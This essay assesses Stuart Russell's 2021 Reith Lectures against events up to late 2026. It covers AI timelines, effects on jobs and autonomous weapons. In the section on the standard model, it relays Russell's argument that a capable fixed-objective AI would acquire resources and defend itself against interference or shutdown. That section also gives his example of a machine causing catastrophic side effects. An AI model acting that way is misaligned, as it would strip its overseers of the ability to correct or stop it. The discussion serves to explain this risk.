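# Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on artificial intelligence, assessed against later events

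## What Russell argued in the four lectures

"Living with Artificial Intelligence" is a series of four radio lectures by the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. BBC Radio 4 broadcast them in December 2021 as that year's Reith Lectures, a series begun in 1948 in which a prominent figure puts a case to a general audience each year. Russell was the first computer scientist to give the lectures, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021). He argued that the usual way of building AI becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, and that researchers should replace it.

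Russell comes from Portsmouth, studied at Oxford and moved to California in the 1980s for a doctorate. He is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group on AI safety. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook. The journalist Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for *The Times* around the time of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, reported that more than 1,000 universities had used the textbook.

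Russell is a campaigner on autonomous weapons as well as an expert. He helped to make *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters and politicians. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) lists two articles he published in the summer of 2021 calling for a ban on such weapons. In *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a 2022 conference paper that examines the second lecture, Keith Scott of De Montfort University accepts Russell's expertise but objects that the BBC gave the subject to someone who was already a party to the dispute.

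| Lecture | Where Russell gave it | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The Biggest Event in Human History | Alan Turing Institute, London | 1 December 2021 |
| 2. AI in Warfare | Whitworth Hall, Manchester | 8 December 2021 |
| 3. AI in the Economy | University of Edinburgh | 15 December 2021 |
| 4. AI: A Future for Humans | National Innovation Centre for Data, Newcastle | 22 December 2021 |

The broadcast dates come, in order, from the New Statesman (2021), Scott, BBC Radio 4's *AI in the economy* (2021) and UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021). Russell recorded all four lectures in the autumn.

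### Sources for the lectures

This account draws on reports by people who heard the lectures and on Russell's own words from the same months, not on the BBC's transcripts. Only *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*, a brief June 2022 summary on the website World Socialism, goes through all four lectures in turn. Its writer calls it sketchy, and much of what follows about lectures 3 and 4 depends on it. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a review by someone who sat in the audience, is a better source for lecture 1. Scott covers lecture 2.

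Russell set out the technical reasoning behind the lectures in a short chapter of November 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, and at greater length in *If We Succeed*, an essay in the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus* (Russell 2022). The essay is close to the first lecture, in places almost word for word. It includes, with small changes, a list of jobs for future machines that Prospect quotes from Russell, including cooking dinner for a hundred guests.

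He also gave a long interview to the World Economic Forum, whose podcast Radio Davos released it as *Rise of the machines* (2022) on 6 January. The Forum released a video version that June, so the interview is sometimes given the later date, but the interviewer mentions having just listened to the lectures. Anything Russell said only in the interview or the essay is good evidence of what he thought that winter, but weaker evidence of what he told the radio audience.

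### AI in late 2021, and the goal beyond it

When Russell spoke, most people encountered AI in search engines, translation tools and the voice assistants on their phones. Large language models already existed. These are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and that developers then train further to follow instructions. OpenAI had released GPT-3, an early example with little of this further training, in 2020, and would release ChatGPT a year after the lectures. In *If We Succeed* Russell credited GPT-3 with "intriguing abilities" to answer questions, but judged such systems' grasp of language "brittle and often parrot-like".

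Russell's subject was what he called general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can quickly learn to do any task humans can do, at least as well as they do. Others call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he chose his term because it sounded less threatening than "superintelligent AI". His definition varied slightly, in ways that matter for judging whether such AI has arrived. In the interview he limited it to tasks that people do with their intellects. In the essay he required high performance wherever humans "or collections of humans" perform well, which raises the standard to what a whole firm or laboratory can do.

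He also denied that there would be a single day when machines overtake people. According to The Day's *The most profound change in human history*, a report for schools on the first lecture, he told the audience that machines have no IQ. A search engine has an enormous memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but remembers nothing. On this view, by the time one system can do everything, it will already have been far ahead of people at many things for a long time.

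### The four lectures

The first lecture was about the stakes of AI. Russell began with the field's history, including Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat its author by 1956, and then asked what would happen if the field reached its goal. The good outcome is a decent standard of living for everyone on Earth. According to the essay, bringing the whole world up to the 88th percentile of living standards in the United States would raise annual output from $76 trillion to about $750 trillion, and the extra income would have a present value of $13.5 quadrillion at a discount rate of 5 per cent. This calculation assumes no revolutionary inventions, only machines that apply existing technology more effectively and everywhere. The bad outcome is that machines take control, which Alan Turing said in 1951 people should expect at some stage. According to the BBC listing, Russell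 repeated a line he shares with Stephen Hawking, that success would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last. As a present-day example, he used social media algorithms, which he said had learned to make their users more predictable.

Despite its broader title, Lecture 2 was a case against lethal autonomous weapons, which locate, select and attack human targets without human supervision. Scott complains that listeners who expected a survey of AI in warfare heard nothing about supply chains or battle planning, where he thought Western armies would use AI first. According to a commentary on the series by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Russell pointed out that such weapons do not need general-purpose AI and that factories could make them cheaply in large numbers. His main worry, in the World Socialism summary, was that every state and armed group would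 eventually have them, which would make wars more likely to start and to escalate. He wanted a global ban and took encouragement from the treaties on chemical weapons, land mines and blinding lasers.

In Edinburgh, Russell discussed what John Maynard Keynes in 1930 called technological unemployment, the job losses that occur when machines replace workers faster than the economy creates new work. Economists' standard reply was that automation makes goods cheaper, which leaves people with more to spend, and their spending creates jobs elsewhere. Russell accepted this, but the effect relies on workers moving from automated sectors to others, and he expected general-purpose AI to cut employment in "virtually all sectors". He also expected the gains to go to the wealthy, and the only near-term remedy he could name was redistribution.

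The last lecture was about control. Russell said the European Union had once asked him whether the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction could become actual law. He had answered that they were illogical and unworkable, and he offered three design principles of his own. He thought companies had a commercial reason to follow them, since a disaster would bring terrible publicity and large payouts. But the rewards for being first to market give companies a reason not to, so he also wanted codes of conduct. APC found this ending optimistic and doubted that rivals such as the United States and China would cooperate as readily as he hoped.

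### The standard model and the ocean

Behind all of this lies one diagnosis. Russell gives the name "standard model" to the usual way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. A route planner receives a destination and a cost for each road, and searches for the cheapest path. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, receives a numerical reward *r* at each step and learns to behave so as to maximise the expected value of

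*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the designers leave out of *r* has no weight at all in the machine's choices.

In Russell's example of what can go wrong, people instruct a very capable machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a catalyst that does this extremely fast, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and everyone suffocates over the next few hours. The machine has made no error in pursuing its objective, which covered only the acidity of seawater. Russell's interviewer at the World Economic Forum recalled the example from the lectures, but it predates them. Fortson quotes a fuller version from the time of Russell's 2019 book.

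Russell replied in the interview that adding oxygen to the objective, the obvious repair, would not be enough. A side effect of the reaction then poisons the fish, so someone adds fish, and after that there is the seaweed. He saw no end to the list. People avoid the problem because they know that they don't know everything others care about. Someone sent out for coffee who finds only an expensive Paris hotel charging 13 euros a cup will come back and ask whether to try next door. A machine in the standard model has no reason to ask, because it treats its objective as complete. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell further argues that a sufficiently capable machine of this kind would acquire resources and defend itself against interference, because an interruption would leave its objective unmet.

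The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Prospect, thinks stories like this one don't make sense when examined. They assume that people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that a machine brilliant at chemistry would fail to understand what its makers meant. The objection about understanding doesn't quite apply to Russell's version, because his machine could know that people want to breathe and still have an objective that gives that fact no weight. The objection about testing is a claim about how carefully companies and governments will behave, which no argument about objectives can answer.

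### The three principles

Russell sets out his alternative in *Human Compatible*. It has three parts:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
2. The machine starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the evidence from which it learns them.

Russell uses "preferences" as a technical term for a person's ranking of all possible futures, in every respect that the person cares about. Nobody could write down such a ranking, and people don't even know parts of their own. Russell told the World Economic Forum that he had no idea whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he could not say how he ranked a future of eating it every day. He uses "behaviour" just as broadly, to include what people say and what they don't do.

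Russell's proposal depends mainly on the second principle. A machine that is unsure whether people mind losing a quarter of their oxygen has a reason to ask before acting. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, since their trying to do so suggests that it is doing something they dislike. Russell and his colleagues have turned the idea into a mathematical model, the assistance game, in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing at the start what they are.

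Russell meant his principles to guide researchers in choosing what problem to set a machine, whereas Asimov's laws are rules that a robot consults as it acts. He also faulted Asimov for ignoring uncertainty, because a self-driving car that had to guarantee no harm to anyone could never drive at all.

The chapter and the essay both concede that a lot is missing. Russell had no settled answer to how a machine should weigh different people's preferences against each other, or what it should do when a person's preferences change, perhaps under the machine's own influence. He also could not say how governments would stop someone from building the dangerous kind of machine anyway, and he noted how badly the world had done at containing malicious software.

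### Four kinds of claim

Russell's claims cannot all be tested in the same way, because some are statements of fact about 2021. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2022, he wrote of these weapons that "they exist now". That statement can be checked against evidence about that period, including evidence that came to light later, but not against weapons built since.

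Russell often combines a factual claim and a policy proposal in the same sentence. An article he wrote with three co-authors in the summer of 2021 was titled "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned". The second half is a proposal, which cannot be true or false, so it is judged here by whether governments took it up and whether later events made the case for it stronger or weaker.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell predicted that over the coming decade AI would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large neural network learns the whole task from data. He expected a return to systems built from separate, interpretable parts and based on logic and probability theory, with deep learning used mainly to process raw perception. He admitted that many colleagues disagreed. The decade runs to 2032, so by December 2026 a little under half of it had passed, which is enough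 to show a direction but not to settle whether he was right.

Russell's warning about control is a conditional forecast. He writes in his essay that people may lose control altogether if increasingly capable machines continue to pursue fixed objectives in the real world. The forecast can be tested only if machines become capable enough while their builders are still using the standard model. Until then, the absence of a catastrophe does not count against him. The behaviour of weaker systems built in the same way is still evidence, and it could either support or weaken his forecast.

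## How soon general-purpose AI would come and what it would do to work

### A median of 2045

According to the World Socialism summary, Russell said in the third lecture that most experts thought general-purpose AI plausible within a few decades. He told the World Economic Forum that most experts considered it very likely by the end of the century, with a median date around 2045. He placed himself "a little more on the conservative side" because he thought the problem was harder than people supposed, but he gave no year of his own.

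That median was early for its time. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061, according to a 2018 paper by Katja Grace and colleagues that Russell cites in his essay. When Grace's group repeated the survey in late 2023, nearly a year after ChatGPT's release, the date had moved up to 2047. This brought researchers' forecasts close to the median Russell had reported and further from his own view.

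It is too early in 2026 to judge a median of 2045, but Russell's reasons for caution are easier to test. In *If We Succeed*, he called it overly optimistic to think that more data and computing power would be enough. Language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any person had ever read, but still understood it poorly. He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in language, in decision-making over long timescales and in how a learner builds on what it already knows, and that nobody could predict when they would come. He quoted John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who in 1977 guessed between five and 500 years.

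### What AI could do by late 2026

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a direct test of whether machines can do people's paid work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), using 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. Two other recent models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 per cent.

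A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the view that the field can't progress without a new idea. But the best model still fails on nearly six projects in ten, and the index excludes jobs that require physical work.

In mathematics, the best AI systems have helped to do what no person had managed. In a note dated 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He and Claude Found a Riemann Proof*, 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected distribution. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules of logic. Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library had declared full confidence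 in the proof (News Made Clear, *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof*, 2026). It originally ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six recent models jobs from its own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

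On this evidence, general-purpose AI in Russell's sense had not arrived by December 2026. The mixed results fit his view that there would be no single day when machines overtook people. The same family of models helped to settle a 167-year-old problem but could not meet a research group's ordinary standards.

Some people close to the field now expect general-purpose AI much sooner than Russell did. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 477* that the world was in the early stages of the singularity, a name for runaway technological change. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is well placed to judge but also has a stake in the matter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was less definite. He wrote in *AI #195* that AI able to do all remote work might arrive within a year if trends continued, but also that it might not.

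### The plateau that did not come

In December 2025, four years after the lectures, Russell was still sceptical. He told Damian Whitworth of The Times, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that language models might have "reached pretty much the plateau" because developers had used up the world's high-quality text. He said the student papers he suspected AI had written were rubbish. He put the chance of the AI investment bubble bursting at 75 per cent and hoped a crash would bring a decade of respite.

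Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had expressed a view similar to his a month earlier, saying that making models another hundred times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they could do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagreed that progress had stalled. He said researchers had learned to get far more out of existing designs, data and training methods (Lyall, *Demis Hassabis*).

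Hassabis was right about 2026. The Riemann proof and the 41.3 per cent figure both came within a year of Russell's remark, and they are inconsistent with a "plateau" in any sense of the word.

Whether the gains of 2026 also refute Russell's claim about breakthroughs depends on what counts as one. On a podcast in February 2026, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), he described reasoning models, which developers train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering, as a second round of scaling. He said that this would not suffice either, and that general-purpose AI was still several major breakthroughs away. A defender could call reasoning models the missing idea, but Russell does not. By his own account, then, the field made those gains without the kind of advance he was waiting for. His claim may still hold for full generality, and the weaknesses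 that Epoch found give it some support, but it was a poor guide to how far the existing methods would go.

His tone has since changed. In November 2026 he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, could within a year be powerful enough to pose a security threat comparable to arming billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). This does not retract his earlier view, since a model can be dangerous without being general, but it fits poorly with the idea that the technology has levelled off.

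### Has the field swung back to logic?

In the essay Russell gave six reasons for expecting a return to modular systems built on logic and probability by 2032. Several were that deep networks need enormous amounts of data, generalise unreliably and lack the prior knowledge that lets a person learn from a few examples. He also thought these weaknesses might cause flagship projects such as self-driving cars to fail, and that engineers would want systems whose knowledge they could inspect and add to directly.

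One reason, which he returned to on the February podcast, was the limit on what a neural network can express. A network is a circuit in which signals pass through a fixed number of layers, whereas a program can loop. A few lines of code can therefore add two numbers of any length, while a circuit built for ten-digit numbers needs extra parts to add eleven-digit ones. Russell thinks that scaling has only hidden this limitation. The argument is sound for a single pass through a network, but it is weaker for language models as people now use them. A model loops when it writes out its working, reads it back and continues, and it can also write and run programs.

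The leading models remain large neural networks, so the pendulum has not swung the way Russell described. The strongest evidence for his view is the work with proof checkers, without which nobody could have trusted 17.4 million lines in a day. A Lean proof consists of explicit, separate statements with exact meanings that can each be checked and reused, and Russell had said that such representations need not be made by hand.

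Russell, however, expected logic to do the reasoning and deep learning to connect it to raw perception. In the Riemann proof, a language model and a mathematician did the reasoning instead, and logic caught the mistakes. The method also needs a checker such as Lean, and none exists for an animation or a research memo. His forecast deserves credit only for the part about logic making AI's work trustworthy.

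Waymo, the driverless taxi company that Russell gave as his example of the modular approach, has since combined that approach with end-to-end training. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that the company trains end to end but that also uses explicit representations of objects and roads.

### Assistants and tutors

Russell's least definite predictions came closest to being right. He wrote that language understanding might advance as image recognition had in the previous decade, which would allow capable personal assistants, good tutoring systems and search engines that reply with answers instead of links. ChatGPT appeared within months of the essay. By the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

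Tutors have a more mixed record. On the February podcast Russell said that a tutor as good as a human one was feasible for schoolchildren and that the obstacles were economic. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 suggest that the way schools use the tutor matters too:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress, as Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026).
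- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor, much like those without one. Students seldom opened the tutor.
- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

### The free twin

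Russell's argument about work starts from a thought experiment he gave in the World Economic Forum interview. He imagined that technology made a twin of every person on Earth, more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He asked how many people would keep their jobs, and answered none. Economists had long believed they could prove that technological unemployment was impossible, but Russell concluded from this example that something was wrong with the proof.

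The twins in Russell's argument are free and unlimited, but real machines need chips and electricity. While those are scarce, owners will put their machines to the most valuable uses and leave other work to people. This scarcity protects jobs better than pay, because if a machine can do an hour's work for £2, no employer has a reason to pay a person £20 for it. The twin argument is therefore at least as much about wages as about employment.

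Economists reply that cheaper goods create work elsewhere, and Russell used a paintbrush analogy to show when this holds. The World Socialism summary mentions the analogy without explaining it, but he had already set it out in *Human Compatible*. If brushes were one hair wide, painting a house would take so long that hardly anyone would pay for it, so there would be almost no painters. Better brushes create work for painters, but still better tools then reduce it. The numbers here are invented, for a town where painters earn £20 an hour and wages are the only cost.

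| Tool | Hours per house | Price per house | Houses painted a year | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny brush | 2,000 | £40,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| Narrow brush | 500 | £10,000 | 20 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary brush | 100 | £2,000 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Roller | 25 | £500 | 400 | 10,000 |
| Robots with one overseer | 1 | £20 | 500 | 500 |

Moving from the narrow brush to the ordinary one cuts the labour per house to a fifth but multiplies customers by ten, so total work doubles. The roller then cuts the labour per house to a quarter but only doubles the customers, so total work halves. After that, nearly everyone who wants a painted house has one. A trade can grow for a century as its tools improve and then shrink as they improve further, and the decline can't be predicted from the earlier growth.

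The same figures partly support the economists' reply. When robots replace rollers, the town's spending on painting falls from £200,000 to £10,000. The £190,000 saved would pay for 9,500 hours of other work at £20 an hour, the same number of hours the painters have lost. But this work replaces the lost hours only if people spend the savings on things that still need human labour. If robots also cook the dinners and dig the gardens, most of the money pays for machine time. General-purpose AI would move every trade down the table at the same time, which is why Russell thought this time would be different.

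People still disagree about what AI will do to work. Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, forecast in November 2026 that superhuman AI could eventually end human employment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Human Employment Will Go Away'* (2026). In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects jobs to change radically. Both could be right, since Lin was describing the eventual outcome and Narayanan was describing how quickly it would arrive.

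### Warehouses, taxis and call centres

Russell gave the World Economic Forum some examples of automation that did not need general-purpose AI. In e-commerce warehouses, robots already brought the shelves to a worker, who picked out the item, a task still too hard for a machine. He said a robot that could pick would eliminate three or four million jobs at once. In May 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch, which it said could handle about 75 per cent of the kinds of item in its warehouses. The sudden job losses Russell described did not follow. Internal documents reported by The New York Times that October suggest a slower change, with Amazon's automation team hoping to avoid hiring more than 600,000 Americans by 2033 as sales grew.

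He also expected a driverless taxi to cost perhaps a quarter of the usual fare, which would threaten some 25 million drivers. Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), even after the company paused driverless freeway trips over incidents at a road closure. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that many rides replace about 5,000 drivers. Fares have not fallen as he predicted. Obi, a company that compares ride prices, found that around the turn of 2026 a Waymo in the San Francisco area cost $19.69 on average, against $17.47 for an Uber and $15.47 for a Lyft. Fares may still fall, since Russell was describing a mature industry.

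Russell thought that machines able to understand language could affect 500 million jobs, on top of 500 million affected by machines' visual perception. Call centres are an obvious place to look for this effect. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that global call centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the call centre workers who left found other service, sales or office jobs, usually on lower pay. Yet the Philippine industry association says that its contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Work may be moving to cheaper countries while chatbots replace some of it, and a global total cannot separate the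 two effects.

The clearest sign of harm is among workers starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) tracked workers by age and occupation using records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among those aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment fell 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The comparison allows for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a bad year at technology companies does not explain the fall. The finding is still a correlation, and the data stop in mid-2025, before the models improved most.

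None of this shows up in the overall unemployment rate. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), against 3.9 per cent in the month of the lectures. Hiring had stalled, which hurts new entrants most and takes a while to raise the unemployment rate. Russell told The Times in December 2025 that he was not convinced AI was about to make millions of jobs redundant, and he called the evidence of its usefulness mixed even for routine programming. He was right about jobs over the following year, but part of his reasoning was that the technology was weak, which stopped being true in 2026. In January 2026 he told Handelsblatt, in *„Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden“* (2026), that AI could soon replace top managers too.

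### Caring for each other, and who pays

Russell hoped that people would find work in interpersonal jobs. He thought they had a lasting advantage over machines there because they know from their own experience what others feel, such as the pain of hitting a thumb with a hammer. He wanted a large research programme on how to improve other people's lives, so that such work would be skilled and well paid. To illustrate the situation at the time, he said that parents paid a babysitter $5 an hour and a surgeon $5,000.

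Health care and social assistance did supply most of America's job growth in 2025, but an ageing population accounts for much of that. Pay still lags, with childcare workers earning a median of $15.41 an hour in May 2024, about two-thirds of the median for all workers. The human advantage in such work may also be smaller than Russell thought. On the February podcast he described messages from people convinced that their chatbot was sentient. Those are disturbed cases, but they show that a machine can persuade someone that it understands without having felt pain itself.

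Russell's starkest claims were that the twins would leave nobody employed and that jobs would decline in virtually all sectors. Both depend on general-purpose AI, so an unemployment rate of 4.0 per cent does not count against them. His call for redistribution also depends on it, and no government appears to have adopted redistribution on any large scale as an answer to AI. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in late 2025, but its aim was to help with the cost of living and to slow emigration.

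## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to ban them

Russell held that autonomous weapons already existed, so his case against them did not depend on general-purpose AI. APC noted his alarm that arms controllers did not see the urgency of regulating them. He had made the same case at greater length that February on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021). The institute campaigns for a ban and produced *Slaughterbots*, and Kallenborn studies drone swarms. A Russian ambassador had recently told arms talks in Geneva that such weapons were 20 or 30 years away. Russell answered by listing products that buyers could already order.

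One was the Harpy, an Israeli aircraft about 11 feet long that can circle an area for up to six hours and dive on anything that matches its target description, such as the signal of an air-defence radar. It is a weak example because Russell's definition covers only weapons that attack human targets. He also treated it as the same weapon as the Harop, whose maker advertises that an operator can call off the attack. The Kargu, a drone about the size of a football, was a better example. Russell said its Turkish maker, STM, advertised autonomous attack and the ability to recognise and track people.

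### Why removing the operator matters

Early objections to these weapons were mostly about mistakes, such as killing civilians or starting a war by misreading a neighbour's movements. Russell told the podcast that he still took these objections seriously but expected accidental civilian deaths to become rarer as the technology improved. Some people even think there is a moral duty to build weapons that distinguish soldiers from civilians better than human soldiers do. Russell's main worry was scalability, a computing term for being able to do a thousand times as much with a thousand times the hardware.

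A person can pilot only about one drone at a time by remote control, so an attack by 10,000 drones needs about 10,000 trained people, and anyone who can recruit and command that many people already has an army. When the drones find their own targets, only the supply of drones limits the attack. Russell imagined someone buying a couple of hundred thousand Kargus to wipe out a city or an ethnic group, and he therefore called such drones weapons of mass destruction. An attacker with that aim would not care how well the drones could spare civilians.

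Kallenborn added that people could not supervise a large swarm even if they wanted to. A security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors, but not 50 feeds of a battle. Even if only 1 per cent of 10,000 drones chose the wrong target, there would be 100 wrong attacks, and drones that share information can pass one drone's mistake to all the others.

*Slaughterbots* dramatises the same argument, with drones that recognise faces and carry a few grams of explosive. In 2017 Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, objected to the film's assumptions that governments would mass-produce the drones as weapons of mass destruction, that they would fail to keep them from terrorists, and that nobody would develop a defence. Scott thought the film owed more to the television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis.

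### The Kargu-2 in Libya

According to Scott, Russell said in the lecture that the Kargu-2 had already been used in Libya. The evidence is a March 2021 report by the UN Security Council's panel of experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo there. The panel wrote that in 2020 forces allied to the government in Tripoli used remotely piloted drones "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 to hunt down the retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. It described the autonomous weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

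The report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya and that the panel thought it could attack by itself. It does not establish that any Kargu-2 did so, because the same sentence covers both piloted and autonomous weapons. It also does not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2. A few months later, STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious reason to say this once newspapers were calling his product a killer robot, though the company had also had a reason to exaggerate the drone's abilities in its advertising.

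So in December 2021 Russell had good reason to say that weapons with this capability existed. It was unclear whether one had ever hunted a person without supervision, and the evidence from Libya could not settle the question.

### Scott's objections

Scott's complaint about the BBC is partly about airtime. Russell spoke for 42 minutes and 41 seconds, or 74 per cent of the programme. Three of those who replied worked in defence: an air commodore, the head of AI at the government's defence laboratory and a director at Fujitsu's defence business. Together they spoke for less than five minutes. Scott would have preferred a panel or a debate, since listeners might otherwise take a campaigner's position for the settled expert view. He grants that this does not make Russell wrong.

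He also called it naive to stop all research in the field, because adversaries would be less scrupulous and a country that did no research could not learn to defend itself. This is a strong argument against banning research, but Russell's articles called for a ban on the weapons. The chemical weapons treaty, one of Russell's models for a ban, allows work on protection. Scott's remaining objection is that some states would cheat, which is a problem for any arms treaty.

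Scott is less consistent about whether the threat was real. He concludes that Russell may have been discussing "a currently non-existent threat", yet earlier he accepts that the Kargu-2 had been used in Libya and calls terrorist use of such weapons a real risk. His view makes most sense as a claim about Western armies, which have to obey the law and follow slow procurement rules. He says that no one he had talked to in the British military's cyber work wanted autonomous weapons, though he admits this is only anecdote.

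Scott argued for putting supply first because most soldiers don't fight. Only 11 per cent of the American soldiers in the Iraq campaign of 2005 were combat troops, so driverless lorries could free more people than robot infantrymen could. AI could also sort the large amounts of data from satellites, vehicles and body cameras, and let commanders rehearse a battle before fighting it. Scott thought such planning might shorten wars and save lives.

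### How autonomous are the drones in Ukraine?

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began eleven weeks after the broadcast, and the war soon proved Russell right about price and numbers. Ukraine built about two million drones in 2024, many of them small quadcopters that cost a few hundred dollars. Pilots still steer most of these using video from the drone.

Drones have gained autonomy mainly at the end of the flight. A pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Kallenborn had predicted on the 2021 podcast that jamming would push armies towards autonomy.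 But a person still chooses what to attack, so these drones fall outside Russell's definition.

Most reports of drones that select their own targets come from interested parties. The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had carried out attacks without human oversight on a small scale. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says that autonomous weapons are now on the battlefield in Ukraine. However, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the Geneva talks in November 2026 spoke only of select instances, and that there had been no widespread rollout. That is probably a fair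 estimate, since campaigners have reason to stress how far the technology has spread.

No autonomous swarm appears to have carried out a mass-casualty attack by December 2026. The largest drone attacks have not depended on autonomous swarms. Russia launched more than 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine in one night in September 2025, but most drones of this type fly to coordinates that people chose beforehand. When Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia in June 2025 to destroy bombers at their bases, President Zelensky said it had used a matching number of operators. Russell feared that autonomy would remove the need for an operator for each drone. The Wall Street Journal reported later that year that Ukrainian units had used software to coordinate groups of drones more than 100 times, typically with three drones and at most eight.

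Judging by the war in Ukraine, Russell was right that the technology was close and cheap, and Scott was wrong to expect supply lorries to come first. The massacre by drone swarm that Russell warned of has not happened, but he did not put a date on it, and turning a drone that follows a chosen target into one that chooses its own mostly requires software.

### Gaza and Iran

The best-documented AI systems used in Gaza advise people and do not attack anyone themselves, but campaigners often mention Gaza and Iran alongside autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, for example, quotes a Stop Killer Robots statement that groups Israel's reported use of autonomous weapons with its reported use of AI tools.

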